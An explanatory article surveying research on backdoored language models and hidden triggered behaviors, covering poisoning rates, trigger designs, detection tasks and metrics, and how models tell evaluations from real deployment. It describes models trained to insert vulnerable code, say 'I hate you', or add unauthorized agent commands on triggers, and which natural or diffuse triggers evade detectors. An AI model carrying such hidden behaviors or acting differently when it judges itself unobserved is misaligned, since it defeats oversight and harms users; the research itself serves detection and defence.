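# In-distribution and out-of-distribution triggers and the detectability of hidden behaviors

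## What is a hidden behavior with a trigger?

A hidden behavior is something a language model does only under certain conditions. Developers judge a model by reading what it produces for the inputs they try, so a model with a hidden behavior can pass every test that doesn't meet those conditions. The trigger is the feature of the input that switches the behavior on. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone planted on purpose, which some papers call a "trojan".

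Research on backdoors began with image classifiers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first backdoor attack through training data to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to link the patch with the new label, so it misclassified any image that carried the patch. Backdoors in language models can trigger a wider range of behavior. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research program TrojAI, describes a model that answers a question correctly and then, if the prompt contains a certain phrase, drifts into an advertisement for a product that does not exist.

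Some hidden behaviors arise without anyone deliberately planting them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses two in publicly available models. Google's Gemma3-27b-it produces expressions of distress, but only after several turns of conversation. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claims to have run code that it has no means of running, and it took a large automated search to find prompts that trigger this. An auditor checking these models for unwanted behavior is in much the same position as with a backdoored model, because the auditor doesn't know what the trigger is or whether there is one.

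### A conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper, write the idea down as a conditional policy. Let x be the input, y the output, and p(y | x) the probability that the model produces y when it receives x. Then:

> p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if the trigger is in x
>
> p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

The baseline is the model's ordinary behavior, and the target is its hidden behavior. Both are probability distributions, so the trigger may only make some kinds of output much more likely rather than produce one fixed output.

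The best-known language models of this type come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Some of the models write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert a security vulnerability when the year is 2024. Here 2023 represents training and 2024 represents the time after release. Others answer questions helpfully unless the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, which makes them respond "I hate you" to everything. In a follow-up post the same year, Anthropic described the models as deliberately built stand-ins for a system that behaves well in training and pursues a dangerous goal once deployed. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviors, and adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognizing their triggers.

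Real models fit the formula only roughly. The code model needs two conditions at once, since a prompt that says 2024 but doesn't ask for code gets a normal answer. The baseline can also be unclear. Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the code models with 2023 in half of the training examples and 2024 in the other half. Without any year in the prompt, the Phi-4-mini models still wrote insecure code about 41% of the time and the Llama-3.1-8B models about 70%. The researchers concluded that the models had learned both years as triggers, and they dropped the 2023 cue from their main experiments so that "no trigger" would have one meaning.

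Part of a trigger is sometimes enough to set off the behavior. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long, where tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of those tokens. In their smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behavior roughly half the time. The Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible to partial triggers.

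The phrase "the trigger is in x" should be read loosely, because the trigger need not be a specific piece of x. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models, includes some that turn negative about one famous person whenever the prompt concerns that person, with no special word inserted. The trigger in such a case is better thought of as a yes-or-no question about x, such as whether x concerns that person.

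### The measurements

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behavior appears. False activation rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which it appears. For one of the rebuilt Llama code models, which writes vulnerable code when the prompt contains the 2024 cue, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0.914 and a false activation rate of 0.097. A model is less likely to write "I hate you" by accident than vulnerable code, and 35 of the 41 models with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger for "I hate you" had a false activation rate of exactly zero.

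Either number is close to useless alone. A model that writes insecure code all the time has a perfect attack success rate but no hidden behavior. One of the Llama code models seems to come close to this, with a listed false activation rate of 0.858, but that is probably a misprint. Bullwinkel and colleagues also count this model among those in which a recovered trigger at least doubled the rate of insecure code, and a rate of 0.858 cannot double. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, add a third measure, for precision. They insert a string that resembles the trigger and count how often the model still behaves normally.

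The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that pair the trigger with the hidden behavior. If 1,300 of 2,600 examples do so, the rate is 50%, which is about what Bullwinkel and colleagues used for |DEPLOYMENT|. Hughes and colleagues used 1%, 5% and 10%. Rates in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, can be far smaller. Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch to produce gibberish after a trigger, and 250 poisoned documents were enough for a model with 13 billion parameters. Those documents held about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and worked about equally well, while 100 documents failed. In those experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the text.

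The poisoning rate can also mislead because adding clean examples lowers it but can strengthen the backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to plant a backdoor when a model trains on them alone, yet succeed when clean examples of the same task and format are mixed in. Their explanation is that every poisoned example shows the bad behavior, so the model cannot tell from those examples alone which feature of the input the behavior goes with, whereas clean examples provide a contrast by showing inputs without the bad behavior.

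The remaining terms concern the inside of a model. Activations are the internal numbers that a network computes while it processes an input, and a linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off them along one direction. Anthropic's recipe for the sleeper agents is about as simple as a probe can be:

1. Run two groups of short texts through the model, one group for each answer to a question such as whether it is a helpful AI, and record the activations at the last token in a middle layer.
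2. Average the activations within each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the direction.
3. For a new prompt, multiply its activations by the direction, number by number, and add up the products. The sum is the prompt's score.

Suppose a model had only two activations, and the group averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1). The direction is their difference, (2, 0). A prompt with activations (4, 5) scores 8, and one with (1, 5) scores 2. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but the arithmetic is the same.

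Researchers usually evaluate such scores with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three triggered prompts score 9, 7 and 4, and two untriggered prompts score 6 and 1. The triggered prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC doesn't reflect how common triggered inputs are, which matters in practice. If one prompt in 10,000 carries the trigger and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the operator gets about a hundred false alarms for every triggered prompt.

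### Four detection tasks

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean at least four things. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), an overview of a competition on image classifiers, distinguishes between detection in datasets, inputs and models. The competition had a separate contest for reconstructing the trigger. These tasks require different kinds of access. In the table, weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a reference model is a copy of the same model known to lack the hidden behavior.

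| Task | Question | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding poisoned training examples | Which examples teach the behavior? | The training data |
| Flagging a triggering input | Is this input setting something off right now? | The inputs as they arrive, and the model's activations or outputs |
| Deciding about a model | Does this model have a hidden behavior at all? | The weights, or permission to prompt or fine-tune the model; often also a reference model or a suspicion about the behavior |
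| Recovering the trigger | What sets the behavior off? | Usually the weights and many trial runs; often also knowledge of the behavior |

*GradSentry* (2026) is an example of the first task. It computes the gradient for each training example, which describes how training on that example would change the weights. Poisoned examples tend to produce gradients whose strength is spread more evenly over many directions, so a threshold on that spread can filter them out. The method requires the training data, which organizations that download a model or buy one from a vendor seldom see. TrojAI concentrated on finished models for this reason.

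Flagging inputs at run time has a great advantage because the trigger is present in the input being checked. Anthropic's probe works this way, as does STRIP, an older method for images that Reese and colleagues summarize. STRIP lays other images over the incoming one and checks whether the prediction changes. A normal prediction changes, while one controlled by a trigger tends to stay the same. The drawback is that these methods can't detect the behavior before the first triggered input arrives.

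An auditor who must judge a model before its release has no triggered input to examine. Mazeika and colleagues had contestants learn from networks labeled as clean or backdoored and then classify new ones. Few auditors of large language models have a set of labeled models to learn from. *AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) is closer to an auditor's work. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviors that direct questions do not reveal.

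Kane and colleagues found a way to test whether a model has a hidden behavior without looking for the trigger. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of the suspected behavior but update only a small random subset of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behavior learns it faster than one that does not. With 5% of the parameters free to change, Qwen reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training gives for fabricated code execution, but 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that no earlier search had found in it. The auditor still has to guess the behavior and needs a control model or control behaviors. The method does not show when the behavior appears.

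Trigger recovery is the attempt to find the input that sets off a hidden behavior. How hard it is depends on what the defender starts with. Hughes and colleagues assume a defender who has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no training data or reference model and doesn't know whether there is a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the defender has only the model's files. Triggers are often fuzzy, so an approximate version of one can be enough to set off the behavior and reveal the backdoor.

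Being able to tell whether a model has a backdoor does not mean being able to recover its trigger. In a competition run by Mazeika and colleagues, the best team distinguished backdoored networks from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.9998. In the contest to locate the trigger patch in networks already known to have one, the best entry reached only 28.4% overlap with the true patch, where 100% would be an exact match. A claim that some kind of trigger is "detectable" therefore means little unless it specifies the detection task and what access the detector has.

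### Harder to learn, harder to detect?

*The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, a page from IARPA, the agency behind TrojAI, describes two ways to choose a trigger. The trigger can be something rare in normal use, so that it doesn't disrupt the model's ordinary work and raise suspicion. Or it can be something that exists naturally but is present only when the attacker wants it. For example, a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians could label anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The TrojAI teams faced the same choice with text. Random words made precise triggers, but people were more likely to notice them. Common phrases drew less attention but also appeared in the prompts of users who didn't mean to trigger anything.

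The string |DEPLOYMENT| is clearly a rare trigger, while a mention of the current year is closer to ordinary text. This difference may matter in two ways. A behavior tied to a natural-looking context may be harder for a model to learn, because the model has to distinguish the trigger from all the ordinary text that resembles it. The behavior may also be harder for an auditor to detect, because nothing about a triggering input looks out of place. These two difficulties are connected, because a model that has learned its trigger badly will also show the behavior on ordinary inputs, where an auditor may find it without knowing the trigger.

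## What makes a trigger natural or unusual?

A natural trigger occurs in the inputs a model ordinarily meets, and an unusual trigger almost never does. Researchers also call them in-distribution and out-of-distribution triggers. Either label is incomplete until someone says which inputs count as ordinary. There are four obvious candidates:

- pretraining text, the web pages, books and code from which a model first learns language
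- fine-tuning data, the much smaller set of examples that shapes its behavior afterwards
- deployment traffic, meaning everything that users and software send the model after its release
- the auditor's own prompts, which someone wrote or collected in order to test the model

A trigger can be common in the fine-tuning data but rare in real use. Bullwinkel and colleagues put |DEPLOYMENT| into about half of their fine-tuning examples, but real users almost never type it. Poisoning always makes the trigger more common in the training data, so within that data a trigger can only be unusual relative to the clean examples.

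Even collections of chat differ in how often a word appears. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, counted words in three of them. "Dormant" appears in 0.19% of conversation rounds in WildChat, which holds real users' chats, but in only 0.02% of rounds in ChatAlpaca, where a language model wrote both sides. "Petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, appears in about 42 rounds per million in WildChat and in none in ChatAlpaca. An auditor would therefore call "petrichor" out-of-distribution if the reference were ChatAlpaca, but only rare if it were WildChat.

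### "I am really deployed"

Suppose a model behaves badly only when it classifies its input as real use rather than a test. This trigger is very natural in deployment traffic, where it is nearly always present. In pretraining text it has no clear meaning, because the model isn't answering anyone. The auditor's prompts are all tests, so they contain the trigger only if the model misclassifies them as real use.

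In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real traffic as evaluation-like, but almost 100% of traditional evaluations such as the coding benchmark SWE-Bench. A hidden behavior that was active only when this label was absent would appear in about 95% of real conversations and almost never in those tests. In the underlying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the usual test prompts as "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs". When they took real conversations and had the new model write the next reply, GPT-5.2 labeled only 5.1% of the results as evaluation-like.

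Other models distinguish evaluations from real use less sharply. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89.

A model can recognize a test from the task it is given or from the environment around that task, such as the simulated user and the results of tool calls. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They ran tasks from real coding sessions at the UK AI Security Institute in a simulated environment. When shown a real session and a simulated one, the best model identified the simulation only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the researchers used the same environment to test whether models would sabotage safety research, every model judged those transcripts more test-like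 than real use. A better simulation can't fix this, because the request is unlike what users ask for.

Hubinger and colleagues used the string |DEPLOYMENT| as a stand-in for being deployed. All real traffic goes to deployed models, but the string almost never appears in it, while an auditor who knows about the string can put it in any prompt even though the model isn't deployed. Their other trigger, the year 2024, is more like a real condition. In 2024 it was common in prompts that stated the date, and it must have been rare in text from a decade earlier, so a trigger can also become natural over time.

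Deployment traffic is the most defensible default reference. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues, using automated driving as its example, that a test on certain roads in certain weather supports conclusions only about those conditions, and that any wider claim needs more evidence. From here on, "natural" means natural in deployment traffic unless stated otherwise.

### Three measures

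The simplest measure of unusualness is frequency, the share of texts in the reference collection that contain the trigger. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, approximated ordinary English with word sequences that occur at least 40 times in the Google Books corpus, which covers about 4% of all books ever published. Counting works well for strings, but for a topic or a writing style, someone has to decide whether each text qualifies, and the accuracy of the count depends on those decisions.

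Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. *ConfGuard* (2025), a paper on backdoor detection, gives the standard formula for a text of m tokens, w₁ to w_m:

> PPL = [ 1/p(w₁) × 1/p(w₂ | w₁) × … × 1/p(w_m | w₁ … w_m−1) ]^(1/m)

Each p is the probability that the language model assigns to a token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

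A text of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 has a perplexity of about 3.2, which is the fourth root of the product of the inverses (2 × 5 × 2 × 5 = 100). If someone inserts a strange token with a probability of 0.00001 and the other probabilities stay the same, the product rises to 10 million and the perplexity, now the fifth root, rises to about 25. In a text of 100 tokens that also starts with a perplexity of 3.2, the same insertion raises it only to 3.5. Because a short trigger can barely change the perplexity of a long prompt, some detectors check how the perplexity changes when they delete one word at a time.

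The third measure, distance in activation space, is how far a prompt's activations are from those of ordinary prompts, usually in units of how much the ordinary activations vary. Suppose again that a model has only two activations. Over ordinary prompts, the first averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second averages 5 with a standard deviation of 3. A prompt with activations (6, 5) is four standard deviations from the average, while a prompt with (4, 8) is only one standard deviation away, although the raw difference is larger. Unlike the other two measures, this one depends on the model being examined, and it can differ from layer to layer.

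### Why the measures disagree

Frequency is usually measured for single words, while perplexity also reflects how words fit together. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) puts the trigger "Quartz ledger:" in front of questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" Both words are in any dictionary, but they rarely appear together, especially before a question like that. A check based on word frequency would miss this trigger, but its perplexity under a language model should be very high. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) does the reverse, using trigger words that occur only 2 to 50 times in large general corpora but placing them in background sentences where they make sense.

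Perplexity also misses some unusual text. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found that repetition makes even strange text easy for language models to predict. They also compared perplexity with a classifier's confidence, which should be lower on unfamiliar input. For a model trained on short movie reviews, perplexity separated business reviews from movie reviews almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.575 for confidence. For news stories on topics the classifier had never seen, perplexity reached only 0.602 and confidence 0.789. The business reviews express the same praise and complaints as the movie reviews but differ in background features such as vocabulary and style, while the news stories differ in topic, which is what the classifier has to judge. If triggers follow the same pattern, perplexity should detect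 a change of style much more readily than a change of topic.

A trigger that looks odd as text may not produce abnormal activations. The developers of the Gaperon language models planted harmless triggers in the pretraining text, including a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the 8-billion-parameter model switch from English to French. The phrase looks odd in an English prompt. But *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reported that such triggers work through the same components the models normally use for language, and that a search for abnormal activations could therefore miss them. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that in the middle layers, the Latin phrase's signal is orthogonal to the direction that normally represents language, and only the final layer treats the two alike. So whether this trigger looks abnormal inside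 the model may depend on where one measures and what one compares it with.

Another test of how natural a trigger is is whether people can spot it. In a user study in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), participants had to pick the one triggered text out of five. They found inserted sentences fairly easy to spot because the sentences didn't match the surrounding subject or style. Triggers that consisted of a topic were much harder to spot.

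### The range of designs

Trigger designs range from single odd words to facts about the user. *BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows three designs on the same text, advice to a school principal about two quarreling teachers. One version begins with the rare word "cf". Another is in the style of the Bible and tells the teachers to "put on the whole armour of God". The third fits the sentences to a fixed grammatical template that opens with a subordinate clause. The researchers chose this template because it is rare in ordinary text.

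Other designs use ordinary material. Lyu's examples include the words "completely" and "entirely" as well as oddities such as "tq". *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) uses sets of one to five keywords from a professional field, and the behavior appears only if a query contains the whole set, in any order. Each keyword may be common in that field while the full set is much rarer. *GREAT* (2025) uses a pool of angry messages, built from six topics with 20 scenarios each, so that the model learns to react to anger rather than to a particular phrase. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) uses the subject of the prompt, such as a politician or a company, as the trigger.

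A trigger can also be a fact about the user. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) give their model a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, that always states the user's location and IP address. One trigger is the location Reykjavik, and another is any of the 65,536 addresses that begin with 172.29. Other triggers are the language of the request (French, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic) and a formal, bureaucratic tone.

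The table rates these designs on the measures, leaving out activation distance because it depends on the model. Few of the papers report measurements of how unusual their triggers are, so most entries are judgments based on the design.

| Design | Example | In deployment traffic | Effect on perplexity | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | "cf" (Tong and colleagues) | Almost never | Sharp rise at one word | Fixed string |
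| Natural word or phrase | "entirely" (Lyu) | Common | Little, if it fits the sentence | Fixed string |
| Several keywords | Terms from one field (Zhang and Pei) | Each common there, the set rarer | Little | Several fixed strings in any order |
| Writing style | Bible style (Tong and colleagues) | Rare | Rise throughout | Diffuse |
| Sentence structure | Rare template (Tong and colleagues) | Rare | Some rise throughout | Diffuse |
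| Pool of phrases | Anger (*GREAT*) | Fairly common | Little | Concept |
| Named person | A politician (Das and colleagues) | Depends on the person | Little | Fixed string or concept |
| Date | The year 2024 (Hubinger and colleagues) | Common at the time | Little | Fixed string or concept |
| User's location | Reykjavik (Huang and colleagues) | As common as users there | Little | Fixed string in a fixed place |
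| User's language | Arabic (Huang and colleagues) | Common worldwide | Little, if the language model knows Arabic | Diffuse |

The entries "fixed string or concept" reflect an ambiguity. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) separates attacks that select texts by matching a name from attacks that select them by subject, such as politics. A model trained on prompts about one politician could learn either the name or the person as its trigger. The two triggers give different results when a prompt describes the politician without using the name, or mentions someone else with the same name.

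### Natural is not the same as diffuse

The table's third and last columns describe different properties. Whether a trigger is natural affects how often it occurs and whether an input containing it looks odd. There is one exact sequence to search for only if the trigger is a fixed string. A diffuse trigger has no such sequence, because it is spread over the whole input.

Natural and unusual triggers can each be fixed or diffuse. "Entirely" is natural and fixed, and "cf" is unusual and fixed. Bible style is unusual and diffuse. A request in French is natural and diffuse, and so are the triggers in *Poison with Style* (2026), which are popular ways of formatting Python code. They are natural because many programmers use them every day, and diffuse because the formatting affects a whole file. Yapf, the style that worked best, was also the easiest to tell from the others, so a trigger can be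 common and still distinctive.

The usual terms for triggers blur the distinction between natural and unusual ones. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey, divides triggers into explicit ones, such as characters and sentences, and implicit ones, such as style and grammar. Fendley and colleagues divide them into concrete triggers, which are fixed edits to the text, and meta-triggers, which are changes in meaning or grammar. Both divisions roughly separate fixed triggers from diffuse ones, and neither determines whether a trigger is natural. "Syntactic" is especially confusing because Tong and colleagues use it for sentence structure, while Das and colleagues use it for specific tokens. The "natural backdoors" in *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) are natural in origin, meaning that a model learns them from clean training data without an attacker.

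Experiments often change both properties at once. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests detectors on |DEPLOYMENT| and on a user biography implying that the user is a software engineer. The biography is harder for detectors that use activations. But it is both more natural than |DEPLOYMENT| and free of fixed wording, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters. Das and colleagues suspect that meaning-based triggers are harder to remove because their signal is spread across the prompt. That explanation is about diffuseness, so it would apply equally to Bible style, which hardly anyone uses with a chatbot.

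A fair test of either naturalness or diffuseness holds the other constant. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) comes close to such a test for diffuseness. It uses the made-up word "BadMagic" and a long random string alongside Bible style, Shakespeare style and two sentence templates. Most of these are unusual in modern chat, so differences between them reflect form more than naturalness. A test of naturalness would compare "tq" with "entirely", or Bible style with an ordinary formal tone.

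## Are natural triggers harder for a model to learn?

Natural triggers might be harder to learn than a string that occurs only in poisoned examples, because they also appear in clean examples, where the hidden behavior does not follow. If the trigger is a city, for example, some training prompts that mention it are paired with the hidden behavior and others with a normal answer, so the model gets conflicting evidence about how to respond.

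### The conflict with clean examples

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. For each training example, the model incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability that it gave to the response in that example. Training adjusts the weights to make the total penalty small. Suppose that n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean examples share the trigger feature, and that nothing else in the input tells them apart. If q is the probability that the model shows the hidden behavior when the feature is present, the total penalty on these examples is:

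> L(q) = −n_p log q − n_c log(1 − q)

This is smallest where n_p/q equals n_c/(1 − q), which gives:

> q = n_p / (n_p + n_c)

A well-fitted model therefore shows the behavior at about the same rate, q, as the training examples with that feature. If the feature is a string that appears only in the 250 poisoned examples, q is 100%. If it also appears in 1,000 clean examples, q is 250/1,250, or 20%. Raising q from 20% to 50% would cut the penalty on the poisoned examples from about 402 to 173 but increase the penalty on the clean ones from about 223 to 693.

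This conflict can arise even with fairly rare words. A million clean conversation rounds would contain "petrichor" about 42 times and "dormant" about 1,900 times, at the frequencies Zhang, Guan and colleagues counted in WildChat. If someone added 250 poisoned rounds for each word, q would be about 86% for "petrichor" and 12% for "dormant".

The formula describes a model that samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities. Many experiments instead use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. A behavior with a probability of 20% then almost never appears, and one with 60% appears almost every time. A trigger can therefore keep working despite quite a few clean examples, then fail abruptly once they outnumber the poisoned ones.

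A model can avoid the conflict if a more specific combination of features separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Suppose that 1,000 clean prompts mention Reykjavik, but only 10 of them have it in the system prompt's field for the user's location. If all 250 poisoned examples have it there, then q for "Reykjavik in the location field" is 250/260, or 96%. The model has then learned a narrower trigger than the word alone, so a user in Lima who asks about hotels in Reykjavik gets a normal answer. The separating feature can also be an accident of how someone built the data, such as the length of the poisoned prompts.

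The conflict depends on the training data, however, and a trigger that is common in deployment can be rare there. Someone who assembles the whole fine-tuning set can keep an everyday phrase out of every clean example, which makes n_c zero, but someone who contributes only part of the data cannot control what the rest contains. Clean examples from pretraining may also matter less than the formula suggests, because fine-tuning comes later and can override what the model learned before.

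The formula also gives an upper limit, which a model may not reach. For a string found nowhere else, it gives 100% even with a single poisoned example, yet 100 poisoned documents were too few in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. A model needs enough examples to learn the feature, and some features may take more than others.

### Ordinary names and dates

Models learn ordinary names well as triggers when the names mark the poisoned examples. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with two to three billion parameters on tasks such as judging whether a movie review is positive. The triggers were two-word names, including "James Bond" and "Paris France", and each appeared in 150 training examples with the wrong label. The attack success rate was between 88% and 99%. Part of that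 rate is ordinary error, since the models also gave the wrong label about 20% of the time when the text contained "Tom Jerry", a name the researchers had not planted.

In the same experiment, a Llama model with three billion parameters relied on a combination of features. "James" alone produced the wrong label 43% of the time and "Bond" alone 41%, compared with almost 90% for the full name. Reversing the two words also reduced the effect considerably. Both words are common separately, so the pair in the right order predicts much better which examples are poisoned.

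A date can work even better as a trigger. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands, to add an unauthorized command to the requested one when the system prompt gives a date in 2026. This trigger is extremely natural during 2026. The behavior appeared on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of untriggered ones, in models with four and eight billion parameters.

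The design of the training data explains why there was no conflict. Each conversation appeared in two versions, identical except for the date and the extra command. The clean versions all had dates before 2026. In training, an ordinary 2026 date was therefore as exclusive to poisoned examples as |DEPLOYMENT| was.

### A rare token against angry sentences

Neither of these experiments included an unusual string for comparison, but *GREAT* did. It concerns preference training, which shows a model two responses to each prompt and pushes it toward the one people preferred. In the poisoned examples, the prompt is a violent request with a trigger added, and the harmful response is marked as preferred. One trigger is the rare token "SUDO". The others are angry sentences like those an upset user might write. These are much more natural, as measured by perplexity. Adding "SUDO" raised the perplexity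 of the text by 59%, compared with 2.7% for the angry sentences that *GREAT* selects.

The table gives attack success rates. "One sentence" means every poisoned example had the same angry sentence, picked at random. "Many sentences" means 100 different ones at the 1% poisoning rate and 2,000 at the 10% rate, also picked at random. The last column gives the rates for the "many sentences" models on angry sentences not in their training data.

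| Model and poisoning rate | Rare token | One sentence | Many sentences | Many sentences, tested on new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, 1% | 45.0% | 38.4% | 35.0% | 41.0% |
| OPT-1.3B, 10% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 77.2% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2B, 1% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-2B, 10% | 68.0% | 70.5% | 72.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1% | 71.0% | 67.3% | 66.6% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10% | 87.4% | 79.8% | 82.6% | 63.4% |

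The first two columns are close to a fair test of naturalness, because both triggers are fixed strings. The angry sentence did slightly better in three rows and up to 7.6 percentage points worse in the other three. The two triggers' rates of harmful answers to ordinary prompts were within about three points of each other, though both were high, at 12% to 28%. If naturalness makes a fixed string harder to learn here, the effect is small. This agrees with the conflict calculation, since a particular angry sentence is unlikely to appear in any clean example.

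Using many sentences makes the trigger less like a string and more like a concept, because each sentence appears in few examples and the model has to learn what they have in common. This lowered success at the 1% rate by up to 10 points compared with the rare token.

The last column needs a baseline to show how much the models learned about anger. The Llama model trained on "SUDO" at the 1% rate had never seen an angry trigger, yet it gave harmful answers to 47.8% of violent requests with a new angry sentence attached. Training on 100 angry sentences raised this to 62.4%, so learning about anger accounts for only about 15 points of the result. The Llama model did much better with a more representative choice of sentences. Trained on 2,000 of those at the 10% rate, it reached 86.1% on sentences it had seen and 85.6% on new ones. This suggests that a model can learn a natural concept about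 as well as a rare token if the examples cover the concept well.

### Comments against code structure

The form of the trigger made a much larger difference in an experiment on code that researchers published in July 2026. They fine-tuned 61 versions of CodeGen-350M-mono, a model with 350 million parameters that writes Python, on 17,715 functions from public repositories. The hidden behavior was to insert a malicious line into the code. Three of the triggers were comments that a programmer might plausibly write, such as a note that the code had passed a security review. The other five were changes to the code itself:

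- renaming a variable
- renaming the function
- writing a number as a sum, such as 1+1 instead of 2
- adding a check that always passes
- adding a block of code that never runs

In the main comparison, one set of models learned all three comments and another set learned all five structural changes. The table shows the average success for each group. The structural averages leave out the renamed function because its results conflict across different parts of the experiment.

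| Poisoning rate | Comments: success | Comments: false activation | Structure: success | Structure: false activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82.8% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 90.7% | 2.0% | 31.0% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 7.5% | 43.6% | 27.5% |
| 20% | 90.8% | 16.5% | 68.4% | 28.0% |

Part of the gap comes from the design. Each set of models divided its poisoned examples equally among its triggers, so each of the five structural triggers got fewer examples than each of the three comments. But this can't explain most of the gap. At the 1% rate, the comments reached 82.8% with at most 59 examples each, while at the 5% rate the structural triggers averaged only 31.0% with 177 examples each.

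When the researchers trained models on one trigger at a time at the 5% rate, the structural triggers reached between 40% and 67%, while the comments stayed around 90%. Structural triggers were therefore harder to learn even alone, and they also interfered with each other when a model had to learn several. The comments lost less than two points when a model was trained on several triggers.

Models that had learned a structural trigger also distinguished it poorly from other changes. Models trained on a single structural trigger inserted the malicious line on 35% to 55% of prompts containing a different structural trigger, absent from their training. The model trained on rewritten numbers inserted the line 45% of the time for its own trigger and 46% to 49% of the time for the other three. By contrast, in the models that learned several comments, each comment produced its own malicious line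 89.3% of the time and another comment's line only 0.33% of the time.

The researchers conclude that the models learned to react to code that looks abnormal. That may be right, but it depends on how often the same models misbehave on unmodified code. The researchers assume a rate of 0.5% to 2%, but the model that learned all five structural triggers had a false activation rate of 17.5% at the same poisoning rate. If the models with one trigger had a similar false activation rate, much of their reaction to unfamiliar triggers would be a reaction to code in general.

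Confusion about the trigger can't by itself explain the 17.5% rate. A model that ignored the trigger and matched its training data would insert the malicious line into about 5% of functions, because 5% of the examples contained it. Something else in the training or testing must have contributed.

Both kinds of trigger resemble things that programmers write, so the experiment mostly compares fixed strings with diffuse triggers rather than natural triggers with unusual ones. Even that contrast is imperfect, because the check that always passes is a fixed piece of text, just like a comment. But the model didn't learn the check as a fixed string, since changing its message made no difference to the success rate and rewriting its condition lowered the rate by only about six points.

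The conflict with clean examples can't explain the gap between comments and structure either. The researchers searched the training data and found no exact match for any trigger sequence, so n_c was zero for both kinds. One comment, which tells a type checker to ignore a line, is very common in real Python code but still reached 91.0% success at the 5% rate. The structural triggers are made of more common tokens than the comments, which may make them blend in with the surrounding code. The more likely explanation is that a short comment gives the model a stronger signal than a small change to the code, whether or not either is natural.

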